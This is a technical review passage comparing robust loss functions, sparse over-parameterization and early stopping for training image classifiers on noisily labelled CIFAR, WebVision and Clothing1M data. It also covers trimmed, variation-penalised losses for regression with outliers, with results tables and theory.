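When a network trained with cross-entropy fits wrong labels, its error on clean images often rises about as fast as the noise rate. Several groups have tested robust losses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by changing only the loss and keeping the network, images and wrong labels fixed. MAE did much better than cross-entropy in some settings and much worse in others.

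### Ten classes

Ou and Zhang trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs, with a learning rate (the step size of gradient descent) that falls smoothly to zero. They scaled each loss so that its largest sample weight was 1, to keep the effective step sizes comparable. For human noise, they used the deliberately bad labels from CIFAR-10N, the relabelled version of the dataset from *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. About 40% of these labels are wrong. The table gives the clean test accuracy after training on clean labels, and the percentage points lost after training on noisy ones.

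| Loss | Clean labels | Asymmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 40% | Symmetric, 60% | Human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.6 | −7.1 | −15.5 | −32.0 | −50.9 | −28.5 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.4 | 90.4 | −7.4 | −6.8 | −23.2 | −45.3 | −21.9 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, q = 0.95 | 89.9 | −5.4 | −3.8 | −10.5 | −27.3 | −15.8 |
| MAE | 89.3 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −4.4 | −11.5 | −10.4 |

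At 40% symmetric noise, cross-entropy lost 31.95 points and MAE only 4.36. Cross-entropy did similar damage in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, where an eight-layer network lost 15.6, 32.4 and 51.6 points at the three symmetric noise rates and 28.6 points on the human labels.

Ou and Zhang also compared the average weight that each loss gave to correctly and wrongly labelled images over all of training. At 40% symmetric noise, a correct label had 0.57 times the weight of a wrong one under cross-entropy and 3.33 times under MAE. Wrong labels made up about 54% of the total weight under cross-entropy and 17% under MAE. On the human labels, their share was about 56% under cross-entropy and 34% under MAE. People tend to mislabel images that resemble another class. A network that has learned the classes well can therefore still give a wrong label a fairly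 high p_y, and MAE then reduces that label's weight less.

Each entry in Ou and Zhang's table is the best of five runs, because a poor initialisation can greatly reduce accuracy. This choice favours losses whose results vary a lot between runs, such as MAE. At 20% asymmetric noise, MAE leads cross-entropy in the table by 87.1% to 83.6%, but it trails in two studies that averaged three runs. Lemire Paquin and colleagues, using the same kind of network, found 84.5% for MAE, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and 85.8% for cross-entropy. Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, found 80.6% and 84.4%.

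MAE falls much further behind cross-entropy when asymmetric noise is stronger. In these experiments the stated rate is the share of wrong labels within the affected classes, so at 40% most trucks are still labelled "truck". At that rate, MAE scored about 58% in both studies and cross-entropy about 75%. The noise-tolerance theorem covers class-dependent noise only if some classifier has a clean risk of zero, which is hard to achieve on small photographs. On handwritten digits, where the classes are much easier to separate, Kurucu and colleagues found that MAE did better at the same noise rate, scoring 97.2% against 84.2% for cross-entropy.

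The size of MAE's lead under symmetric noise also depends on how well the experimenters tuned cross-entropy. At 40% noise, Kurucu and colleagues measured 83.9% for MAE and 58.0% for cross-entropy, with the customary weight decay of 0.0001. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for each loss. MAE did best with the customary value and scored 84.3%, while cross-entropy did best with a value fifty times as large and scored 69.7%. Tuning cross-entropy's weight decay thus reduced the gap from about 26 points to 15.

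### A hundred classes

Ou and Zhang trained a ResNet34 on clean CIFAR-100 labels for 200 epochs and reached a test accuracy of 71.02% with cross-entropy but only 9.85% with MAE. Overfitting cannot explain the difference, because the MAE network classified only 10.32% of its training images correctly, against 99.97% for cross-entropy. Averaged over training, the updates were about 310 times smaller under MAE than under cross-entropy, compared with only 11 times smaller on CIFAR-10. The learning rate reached zero before the MAE network had learned much, as expected from the slow-start argument.

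In other runs, plain MAE scored between 3.7% and 16.7% on clean CIFAR-100. The results vary even within Ou and Zhang's paper, which gives 3.69% in a second table.

Their remedy, the rescaled margin, multiplies each margin by τ/5.1, where −5.1 is the mean starting margin and τ is a tunable parameter. At 40% symmetric noise they used τ = 2.6, which raises the starting weight to about 26% of its maximum. The table gives test accuracies in percent on CIFAR-100, where guessing among the 100 classes scores 1%.

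| Loss | Clean | Symmetric, 20% | Symmetric, 40% | Symmetric, 60% | Symmetric, 80% | Asymmetric, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.3 | 56.5 | 39.9 | 21.4 | 7.6 | 40.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 63.1 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 45.3 | 17.4 | 40.9 |
| MAE | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| MAE, rescaled | 71.0 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 49.2 | 24.4 | 44.5 |

Rescaling raised MAE's accuracy from 1.29% to 60.57% at 40% symmetric noise, where cross-entropy reached 39.92%. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 40% of which are wrong, it raised MAE's accuracy from 2.1% to 54.7%. On clean labels, using the rescaled loss reduced accuracy very little.

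Two features of the comparison favour the rescaled loss. Ou and Zhang took the figures for the two cross-entropy losses from the 2021 paper on asymmetric losses instead of running them again, but this matters little, since other groups get between 40 and 41% for cross-entropy at 40% noise with standard settings. More importantly, they tuned τ for each kind and rate of noise, from 2.0 on clean labels to 3.0 at 60% symmetric noise. Someone who does not know how many labels are wrong would have to choose τ another way, such as with a validation set.

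Rescaling also corrected MAE's poor performance on WebVision, a large collection of web images with noisy labels. Ou and Zhang trained a ResNet50 once on each of three subsets of the classes.

| Number of classes | Cross-entropy | MAE | MAE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4 | 3.7 | 66.7 |
| 200 | 70.3 | 0.5 | 71.9 |
| 400 | 70.2 | 0.25 | 71.9 |

With 200 and 400 classes, plain MAE has exactly the accuracy of guessing. Rescaled MAE beats cross-entropy by only 0.3 to 1.7 points, compared with 21 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% synthetic noise. Each entry comes from a single run, so even the sign of such small differences is uncertain.

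### The starting point and the training schedule

A network that fits every wrong label has a lower MAE on its training set than one that predicts the true classes. If the loss's minimum protected the network from wrong labels, the starting point of training would not matter. Olmin and Lindsten tested this on 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 500 units and about 400,000 parameters. They gave 0, 30 or 50% of the images a wrong label, with all wrong classes equally likely, and trained with Adam at a constant learning rate.

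With cross-entropy, the network fitted nearly all its training labels within 500 epochs at every noise level, and its accuracy on clean test images fell as training went on. With MAE and random initial weights, test accuracy stayed high even with noisy labels. Olmin and Lindsten then trained with MAE from the weights the cross-entropy network had reached after 500 epochs. These networks behaved much like those trained with cross-entropy alone, and ended with a lower training loss than the MAE networks that started from random weights.

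With the same loss, data and architecture, a network could either overfit or not, and the overfitted network reached a lower training loss. Tukey's biweight behaves the same way in linear regression. Olmin and Lindsten conclude that the randomly initialised networks are stuck in local minima, but these networks may instead be on a very flat stretch of the loss. MAE's sample weights never reach zero, so the network could still slowly fit the wrong labels.

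In Ou and Zhang's experiments on the same digits with symmetric noise, a network trained with MAE at a constant learning rate eventually overfitted the wrong labels, as a network trained with cross-entropy does. A network trained with cross-entropy resisted the noise when they either raised or lowered its constant learning rate. A low rate slows learning, so the correct labels keep enough weight to counter the wrong ones. They argue that a high rate strengthens the tendency of training on small random batches to avoid solutions that fit individual examples.

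In shorter runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Ou and Zhang tracked the margins of correctly and wrongly labelled images. Under cross-entropy, the margins of the wrongly labelled images rose throughout training as the network learned the wrong labels. Under the more robust losses, these margins fell as the network raised its scores for the true classes and gradually unlearned the wrong labels. The small sample weights then kept it from relearning them. The good results for MAE on CIFAR-10 therefore come from networks that had not interpolated their training data by the end of training.

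If training time and learning rate matter this much, the schedule should change the ranking of the losses. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a ResNet34 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with two schedules. The usual one, cosine annealing, lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero. The other keeps it constant for 95% of training, then divides it by ten. The table gives test accuracies in percent at a noise rate of 40%, and includes the unhinged loss, which gives every example the same weight.

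| Loss | Symmetric, smooth decline | Symmetric, one late step | Asymmetric, smooth decline | Asymmetric, one late step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 47.8 | 50.6 | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 56.4 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 49.0 |
| Unhinged | 59.9 | 65.6 | 42.6 | 64.8 |

With the smooth decline, none of the nine robust losses in the study beat cross-entropy on asymmetric noise at this rate. With the late step, the unhinged loss gained 22 points and led cross-entropy by 16. The columns also differ in weight decay, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues used a smaller value with the late step for generalized cross-entropy and the unhinged loss, but not for cross-entropy. Still, the result agrees with Ou and Zhang's account, in which a long phase of small steps gives the network time to fit individual wrong labels. The late step shortens this phase to ten epochs.

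### New losses of 2025 and 2026

Most new losses aim to learn as fast as cross-entropy and to discount wrong labels as strongly as MAE. Kurucu and colleagues let training choose the balance. Their fractional classification loss is

(−log p_y)^(1 − μ) / Γ(2 − μ) + MAE,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. At μ = 0 this is cross-entropy plus MAE, and at μ = 1 the first term is a constant, which leaves only MAE. The method starts at μ = 0.5, waits for five epochs, and then updates μ by gradient descent once per epoch. At high noise rates μ moved close to 1. On clean labels it rose at first and then fell towards 0.

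The derivative of the loss with respect to μ explains this. At μ = 0.5, an example pushes μ up if its p_y is below about 0.35, and down otherwise. Wrong labels have low p_y as long as the network has not fitted them, so many wrong labels make the loss more robust. But if the network memorises them, their p_y rises and they push μ down, towards cross-entropy.

Complete interpolation also minimizes the total loss, reducing it to zero at any μ below 1, whereas at μ = 1 every example has a loss of at least 1. Liu and colleagues' argument about global minima therefore applies to the adaptive loss too. The outcome again depended on the starting point. At 60% noise, runs that began with μ at 0 or 0.25 moved towards MAE too slowly and ended with lower accuracy than runs that began at 0.5 or above.

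Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose α-MAE, which is (1 − α) times the unhinged loss plus αK times MAE for K classes. Under the smooth schedule, they tuned α to 2. The loss is then 2K times MAE minus the unhinged loss, so it lies beyond MAE rather than between the two. Because the unhinged loss has no minimum, they first divide the vector of scores by its norm.

This step may also explain why MAE no longer starts slowly. If the probabilities come directly from scores of length 1, p_y can only range from about 0.4% to 2.7% with 100 classes, so MAE's sample weights differ by a factor of at most about seven. Dividing by the length also gives the loss a minimum that a network fitting every label can reach.

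*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* builds two losses, BEF from an exponential function and BQF from a quadratic one. Each combines two terms. The first subtracts a multiple of the losses on all other labels from the loss on the given label. With the multiple 1/(K − 1), this is the symmetric part that Lemire Paquin and colleagues derived, up to a constant factor. The second compares the given label with each other class in turn, using the ratio p_y/(p_y + p_i). The idea is that memorisation late in training raises the probabilities of several irrelevant classes at once, which the pairwise ratios penalise.

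The table compares one new loss from each study with cross-entropy from the same study, since the baselines differ between studies. All figures are test accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, Kurucu and colleagues | 58.0 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
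| Fractional loss | 86.1 | 75.9 | 70.6 | 59.2 | 43.1 |
| Cross-entropy, Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 69.7 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 45.5 |
| α-MAE | 88.2 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 42.0 |
| Cross-entropy, study of BEF and BQF | 58.1 | 73.6 | 71.4 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| BQF | 87.6 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 60.3 |

Under symmetric noise, every new loss beats cross-entropy by about 18 points or more with little or no drop in accuracy on clean labels, an advance on plain MAE. Asymmetric noise is harder. The fractional loss and α-MAE gain at most 2 points, and α-MAE loses 3.5 on CIFAR-100, although it reached 65.0% there with the late-step schedule and a different α. Only BQF clearly improves on cross-entropy in both asymmetric columns. In the same experiments, Joint Asymmetric Loss, a 2025 method, also did well on CIFAR-100, with 56.7%.

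Kurucu and colleagues report 99.97% accuracy for the fractional loss on clean handwritten digits, or about three mistakes in 10,000 test images, and 99.90% with 40% wrong labels. This is hard to believe, given that every other loss scored between 99.06 and 99.35% on the clean digits with the same small network. Their CIFAR results are in line with those of other groups.

### The last epoch and the best one

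A network's accuracy under label noise usually rises and then falls, so a comparison of losses depends on when one measures accuracy. Ou and Zhang give their clean-label results at the final training step, and the cross-entropy results in the newer studies also seem to come from the end of training. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* reports cross-entropy accuracies of 74.8, 58.1, 38.8 and 19.2% on CIFAR-10 at symmetric noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80%. These are close to the 80, 60, 40 and 20% expected of a network that has fitted its wrong labels and errs about as often as they occur, as Mallinar and colleagues observed. The network would probably have scored much higher at its best epoch.

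The benchmarks thus compare robust losses with cross-entropy networks that have trained well past their best point. This comparison is fair for someone who trains to the end, but it exaggerates the benefit of robust losses for someone who keeps the network that scores best on held-out images. Under symmetric noise, the held-out labels need not be clean, because accuracy on noisy labels ranks classifiers in the same order as accuracy on clean labels. Under class-dependent noise, the order can change, because a network that repeats the common labelling mistakes can outscore a more accurate one on noisy labels.

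With early stopping, Olmin and Lindsten's network scored 98.4% on clean test data in a two-class toy problem, despite 20% of the training labels being flipped, compared with 99.2% after training on clean labels. The problem is far simpler than CIFAR-10, so this result is little evidence of how well early stopping would work there.

### Human and web labels

The advantage of robust losses shrinks when the mistakes are real. The same networks as in the table of new losses, trained on human labels in the study that proposes BEF and BQF, had these test accuracies in percent:

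| Loss | CIFAR-10N, aggregated labels | CIFAR-10N, worst labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.1 | 61.8 | 49.7 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.3 | 75.3 | 51.6 |
| Normalized cross-entropy plus MAE | 89.0 | 79.8 | 55.1 |
| BQF | 89.8 | 81.8 | 59.8 |

About 40% of the labels are wrong in both CIFAR-100N and the "worst" label set of CIFAR-10N, so these results can be compared with those for symmetric noise at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, BQF's lead over cross-entropy is 20 points with human labels and 30 with symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100, the leads are 10 and 25 points. The CIFAR-100 lead is smaller with human labels both because cross-entropy does better than with symmetric noise and because BQF does worse. With the aggregated labels of CIFAR-10N, which contain far fewer errors, the lead is under 5 points.

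Lemire Paquin and colleagues obtained similar accuracies for α-MAE, 81.3% on the worst labels and 59.4% on CIFAR-100N, using settings tuned only on synthetic noise. Their table of results on human labels leaves out cross-entropy and plain MAE, so it is useful for ranking robust losses but not for judging how much they help.

Experiments on the 50-class version of WebVision differ in how much robust losses help, partly because their baselines differ. The table gives accuracy in percent on WebVision's own validation images.

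| Study | Cross-entropy | Generalized cross-entropy | Best new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and Zhang | 66.4 | – | 66.7 (rescaled MAE) |
| Study of BEF and BQF | 65.5 | 69.9 | 72.2 (BEF) |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues | 61.2 | 59.4 | 74.0 (SGCE) |

SGCE is the symmetric part of generalized cross-entropy. Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained it on WebVision with the late-step schedule, which had improved most losses on CIFAR-100. Some of SGCE's 13-point lead may therefore come from the schedule. Generalized cross-entropy beats ordinary cross-entropy by more than 4 points in one study and trails it by almost 2 in another. The cross-entropy results span 5 points, nearly as much as the lead the second study reports for its own loss.

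The gains are smallest on Clothing1M, a set of about a million photographs of clothes in 14 categories with naturally noisy labels. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* fine-tunes a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet on these photographs. Cross-entropy reached 67.95% accuracy and BEF 69.97%. Generalized cross-entropy, published in 2018, reached 69.07%, so the losses of the following eight years added less than a percentage point.

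## Tests of methods that add regularisation or model the corruption

Robust losses protected networks on CIFAR-10 only until the networks fitted the wrong labels. Other methods add an explicit safeguard, such as a variable for each label that absorbs its error, a limit on training time, or a penalty on how sharply the fitted function varies.

### A separate variable for each label's error

In the paper where they reject absolute error for interpolating models, Liu and colleagues also propose sparse over-parameterization (SOP). SOP gives every training example its own vector sᵢ, with one entry per class, and trains the network's output plus this vector, f(xᵢ) + sᵢ, to match the label. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the network can keep predicting "cat" while sᵢ adds 1 to the entry for "dog" and subtracts 1 from the entry for "cat". New images have no such vector, so the network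 alone makes the prediction.

Adding parameters to an already overparametrized model would seem to make overfitting worse. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) describes the method as storing two numbers per class for each example, which makes a million extra parameters for 50,000 images in ten classes. Liu and colleagues point out that a network that fits every label with all the sᵢ at zero is also a global minimum. The loss therefore does not favour the desired solution, and the result depends on how training proceeds.

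The method writes the vector as sᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², entry by entry, and starts u and v at random values of about 10⁻⁸. It also gives u and v their own learning rate, α times the network's.

The effect is easiest to see with a single output, squared error and very small steps. Let γ be the common starting value of u and v, and let A be the example's accumulated residual, which is the sum over training time of the label minus f + s. Gradient descent changes u in proportion to u itself, so u grows exponentially with A while v shrinks, and

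s = γ²(exp(4αA) − exp(−4αA)).

With γ = 10⁻⁸ and α = 10, s is about 10⁻⁸ when A is 0.46, about 0.008 when A is 0.8, and 1 when A is 0.92. So s stays close to zero until the accumulated residual nears a threshold, and then it grows very quickly.

The network usually fits correct labels before wrong ones, so few correctly labelled images accumulate enough residual to reach the threshold. The residual of a wrong label persists until its accumulated value reaches the threshold. After that, s accounts for the error, and the example stops influencing the network.

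For images, Liu and colleagues modified the method so that sᵢ can only raise the entry of the labelled class and only lower the others, and they kept u and v between −1 and 1. They trained the network and u with cross-entropy but v with squared error, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to v does not depend on which wrong class the network favours.

### Results on images

With 0, 20 and 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, an 18-layer network trained with SOP reached training accuracies of nearly 100, 80 and 60%. The network fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, although together with the variables that SOP adds it could interpolate all of them. Its test accuracy did not drop at the end of training, whereas with cross-entropy it did.

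The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test data of a ResNet34 trained on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise, averaged over five runs. Early-learning regularization is an earlier method that uses the network's predictions during training to correct labels.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.32 | 82.65 | 76.15 | 59.28 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 89.83 | 87.13 | 82.54 | 64.07 |
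| Early-learning regularization | 91.16 | 89.15 | 86.12 | 73.86 |
| SOP | 93.18 | 90.09 | 86.76 | 68.32 |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, SOP's accuracy is 7.4 points higher than cross-entropy's and 3.0 points higher than generalized cross-entropy's. The gaps are larger on CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, where SOP reaches 70.12%, cross-entropy 45.23% and generalized cross-entropy 61.77%. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, early-learning regularization is well ahead of SOP, perhaps because the label errors are no longer sparse.

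The cross-entropy baseline is unusually strong. Other groups measured accuracies between 58 and 70% on CIFAR-10 at 40% noise. Differences in architecture and in when each group measured accuracy during training may explain part of the gap. A more serious problem is that the comparison omits MAE, both with and without a weight penalty, although the paper's argument for SOP depends on the failure of absolute error.

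Liu and colleagues tested only an extended version of their method, SOP+, on class-dependent (asymmetric) noise. SOP+ adds one penalty for predictions that change when an image is altered slightly and another for predictions that neglect some classes. With 40% asymmetric noise, it reached 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 78.0% on CIFAR-100, against 82.2% and 43.3% for cross-entropy. DivideMix, which trains two networks and treats some of the data as unlabelled, reached 93.4% and 72.1%. SOP+ took 2.1 hours to train on CIFAR-10, and DivideMix took 5.4 hours. Since the paper doesn't test the added penalties separately, these results do not show how much the variables sᵢ contribute.

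The same problem affects the results on human labels, again in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10N, aggregated | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100, original labels | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.92 | 87.77 | 77.69 | 76.70 | 55.50 |
| SOP+ | 96.38 | 95.61 | 93.24 | 78.91 | 67.81 |

SOP+ is 3.5 points more accurate than cross-entropy even on the original CIFAR-10 labels, so part of its lead is unrelated to label noise. The cross-entropy figures also come from another paper and a different network. A fairer comparison is how much accuracy each method loses when it trains on human labels instead of the original ones. On the worst CIFAR-10N labels, cross-entropy loses 15.2 points and SOP+ loses 3.1. On CIFAR-100N, cross-entropy loses 21.2 points and SOP+ loses 11.1, which is more than half as much.

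The results on web data are for plain SOP. On Clothing1M, where an estimated 38.5% of the labels are wrong, it reached 73.5% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for cross-entropy. This 4.4-point gain is about twice that of the best new robust loss in the later experiments on the same data. However, the best competing method in the paper scored 73.2%, and on the 50-class version of WebVision, SOP scored 76.6% and early-learning regularization 76.2%. Liu and colleagues took the competitors' figures from the original papers and give no spread between runs, so leads this small are weak evidence that SOP is better.

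Two later papers build on the method. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* combines it with a technique that uses extra information available only during training, and finds that their gains add up. *Coordinated Sparse Recovery of Label Noise* (2024) argues that a lack of coordination in this kind of training worsens generalisation, an effect it says earlier work had not examined.

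### What the theory of SOP proves

Liu and colleagues analyse a linear model y = Jθ + s, where θ contains the p parameters, s the label errors, and each of the N rows of the matrix J describes one example. For a very wide network, J holds the derivatives of its outputs. Training starts at θ = 0 and minimises squared error. As the starting value γ goes to zero, with the ratio of learning rates set to α = −log γ/(2λ), training ends at the solution of

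minimise ½‖θ‖² + λ(|s₁| + … + |s_N|) subject to y = Jθ + s.

Here λ is the threshold for the accumulated residual. Each example moves θ by its accumulated residual times its row of J, so λ also limits how far any one example can move θ. In a simulation with 20 examples and 40 parameters, gradient descent and a standard solver for this problem gave nearly the same answers whenever α and λ satisfied the formula.

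The constraint determines s, so one can replace it with y − Jθ. The problem then becomes

minimise ½‖θ‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute residuals of Jθ).

This is absolute error plus a penalty on the weights of strength μ = 1/λ, in the notation used earlier. In the example with the typing error and λ = 1, SOP predicts 1 for the correct example and 2 for the outlier, and its variable s absorbs the remaining 99. For λ of 67 or more, the same model fits the outlier exactly and s is zero. In this linear model, SOP therefore protects against outliers as well as a penalised absolute error does, and only if α is large enough.

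The theorem on recovery nevertheless asks for a small α. It states that training finds the true θ and s for every λ above some level, provided that

k² · r < N/(4c),

where k is the number of wrong labels and r is the rank of J, the number of independent directions in which the model's predictions can vary. The coherence c measures how far the predictions can concentrate on single examples. Its lowest possible value is 1, when every example has equal weight.

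The rank condition explains the conflict over α. If r is much smaller than N, the model cannot fit arbitrary labels, even if it has more parameters than examples. Under low coherence, fitting one wrong label would force errors on many correct ones, much as in a small regression. A large λ then does no harm because no interpolator exists, unlike in the example with the typing error.

The proof also shows that under these conditions, minimising the sum of the absolute values of s alone recovers the true errors. Plain absolute error, which SOP is meant to replace, therefore succeeds wherever the theorem applies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their linear model, unlike a deep network, cannot overfit corrupted labels, so the theorem does not test their claim that absolute error fails in models that can overfit them.

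Its conditions are also far from those of the experiments. With 50,000 examples, rank 10 and the lowest possible coherence, k² must be below 1,250, so at most 35 labels (0.07%) can be wrong. In simulations with 100 examples and 150 parameters, recovery worked only when both the rank and the number of wrong labels were small.

### A proof that stopping early works

Stopping before the network fits the wrong labels requires no new loss. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that it works for networks with one hidden layer and ordinary squared error, under strong assumptions about the data:

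- The inputs have length 1 and lie in K tight clusters of roughly equal size, each point within a small distance ε of its cluster's centre.
- All points in a cluster have the same true class, and the classes correspond to numbers between −1 and 1 that are at least δ apart.
- In each cluster, at most a share ρ of the labels is wrong, with ρ no larger than δ/8. The wrong labels may be chosen in any way.

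If the network is wide enough and ε is small enough, then with high probability gradient descent reaches a network that assigns the correct class to every input within ε of a centre, including every mislabelled training example. The number of steps needed does not depend on the sample size.

The network's predictions at points in the same cluster have almost the same derivatives with respect to the weights, so each training step moves these predictions together. Their common prediction approaches the average label of the cluster. Wrong labels shift this average by at most 2ρ, which is no more than δ/4, while a shift of δ/2 is needed to reach the nearest wrong class. To fit a single wrong label, the network must separate points that almost coincide. Li and colleagues prove that its weights must then move a distance of at least order δ/ε from their initial values, which takes many more steps.

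With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. The network has only one output, so ten classes must share the same interval. The closest two labels are then at most 2/9 apart, which lowers the limit to 2.8%. Li and colleagues would like to remove this dependence on the number of classes. The assumption of tight, pure clusters is harder to relax, because images from different classes can look alike.

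They found some of the same structure in real data. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, they computed the matrix of derivatives of a network with about 270,000 parameters. Only 10 to 20 of its singular values, which measure how strongly training can move the predictions in each direction, exceeded a tenth of the largest. On handwritten digits, a network with 4.8 million parameters fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly after 200 epochs and lost accuracy on new digits. With early stopping, it predicted the true class for nearly all its training digits, even when half of them had random labels.

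The proof keeps the weights close to their starting point, but in practice they often move away from it. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops this restriction for a small convolutional network. Each input has one patch that reveals the class and one patch of random noise. At the end of a first stage of training, the network classifies every training example by its true class, including the mislabelled ones. Later, as the training loss goes to zero, it fits a constant share of the wrong labels by memorising their noise patches. Its test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, or at least 10% if both rates are 20%.

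This lower bound depends on an unusual test distribution. Han and colleagues build each test input from a noise patch of the training set plus fresh noise, to imitate misleading features that recur in real data, so a test image can resemble a memorised example. Their theorem requires noise of very high dimension. Entirely new noise patches would then be nearly perpendicular to the memorised ones, so the harm would presumably be smaller on test inputs that contain new patches.

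### Networks that gain nothing from stopping

Recent experiments suggest that large, deep networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, using 2,800 correctly labelled images of each and 1,400 images of cars with random labels. They trained for 1,500 epochs with squared error and no weight decay. Models with fixed features, and small or shallow networks, got worse on new cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had classified every car according to its random label, and got hardly any worse afterwards.

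This design is an easy case, since no cat or dog has a wrong label and the test set contains no cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the test with randomised labels on some cats and dogs instead, and saw the same pattern. The pattern also held with cross-entropy loss, data augmentation and a declining learning rate.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Mallinar and colleagues, whose large network ended with a clean error about equal to the flip rate, but the tasks differ. Separating animals from vehicles is easy, so the damage from wrong labels is easy to see. With only a few thousand images of cats and dogs, the lack of data causes many errors, which may hide some of that damage. Also, a random label is correct about half the time when there are two classes, so 20% random labels means only about 10% wrong ones.

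For kernel regression, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculate exactly when stopping helps. Inputs are uniform on a sphere whose dimension grows in proportion to the sample. A share ε of the labels (no longer a distance) is random, and the rest follow a linear rule. In this limit, the kernel acts as a linear part of strength a plus a part of strength b that affects only the prediction at each training point itself. Without this second part, the model could not fit the random labels. At new inputs, the fully trained interpolator predicts exactly like linear ridge regression with a penalty of b/a, and the best such penalty is

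π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

With 20% random labels, the best penalty is 1.45. If b/a is at least that large, the test error falls until the model interpolates, so stopping early increases it. If b/a is smaller, the error eventually rises, so the best stopping time is finite. When b/a equals the best penalty, the interpolator has a lower test error than any other kernel of this type reaches at any point in training.

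Even when early stopping helps, the gain over training to the end can be small. For b/a = 1.89, early stopping gains nothing up to 26% random labels, and above that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. When b/a is too small, a well-chosen ridge penalty does better than the best stopping time. The calculation shows that interpolation can beat early stopping under label noise, but it does not explain why deep networks behave this way.

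### Trimming outliers and penalising variation

In regression, Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, found that a network trained with a robust loss alone still follows the outliers. They train with a trimmed loss, which ignores the largest residuals, as least trimmed squares does. On its own, this loss has the same weakness as absolute error. If it keeps 90 of 100 examples, any function that fits 90 of them exactly has a loss of zero, including one that also fits all the outliers.

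They therefore add a penalty on the variation of the function:

½ · (trimmed loss) + λ · (integral of the squared k-th derivatives of f over the input region).

For k = 1 the penalty measures how steep the function is, and for k = 2 how sharply it bends. A network can fit an isolated outlier only with a narrow spike, which has large derivatives, so the objective is lower when the outlier is among the dropped examples. They estimate the integral at random points in each training step, since computing it exactly would be too slow. They note that ordinary weight decay usually does not solve the problem, because weight size is a poor indicator of how sharply the function varies.

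The simulations used 100 training points on a grid in two dimensions. The responses came from a known function with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2, and three responses were replaced by values near 5. The networks had three hidden layers of 100 units, or about 20,600 parameters. The table gives the mean squared error on 10,000 new points, averaged over five runs, for each of four functions, three of them wavy or curved surfaces and one a plane.

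| Method | Checkered | Volcano | Stripe | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, Huber loss | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.001 |
| Network, Huber loss | 0.634 | 1.031 | 0.488 | 0.043 |
| Network, Tukey's biweight | 0.458 | 0.413 | 0.304 | 0.017 |
| Network, trimmed loss and penalty (k = 2) | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

On the checkered and volcano surfaces, networks with a robust loss did worse than a plane, which cannot represent either surface. Their results also varied greatly between runs. On the checkered surface, the standard deviation was 0.608 for the Huber loss and 0.655 for the biweight, compared with 0.016 for the combined method.

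In a further test on the checkered surface, the error was 0.187 with the trimmed loss alone, 0.356 with the penalty alone, and 0.064 with both. With trimming alone, the network was accurate over most of the region but had sharp peaks at the outliers. The penalty alone prevented these peaks, but the outliers distorted the prediction over the whole region.

Okuno and Yagishita also used three small public datasets, with 345 to 414 rows, and raised 5% of the training responses by two standard deviations. On car fuel consumption, four robust baselines had errors between 0.75 and 1.13, against 0.21 to 0.23 for versions of the combined method. On house prices, the errors were 1.09 to 2.15 for the baselines and 0.45 to 0.48 for the combined method. On data about liver disorders, a baseline that repeatedly discards examples with high loss did best, with an error of 1.15 against at least 1.55. None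 of these comparisons includes training on clean data. With so few rows, some of the gain probably comes from the penalty preventing overfitting to ordinary noise rather than to the outliers.

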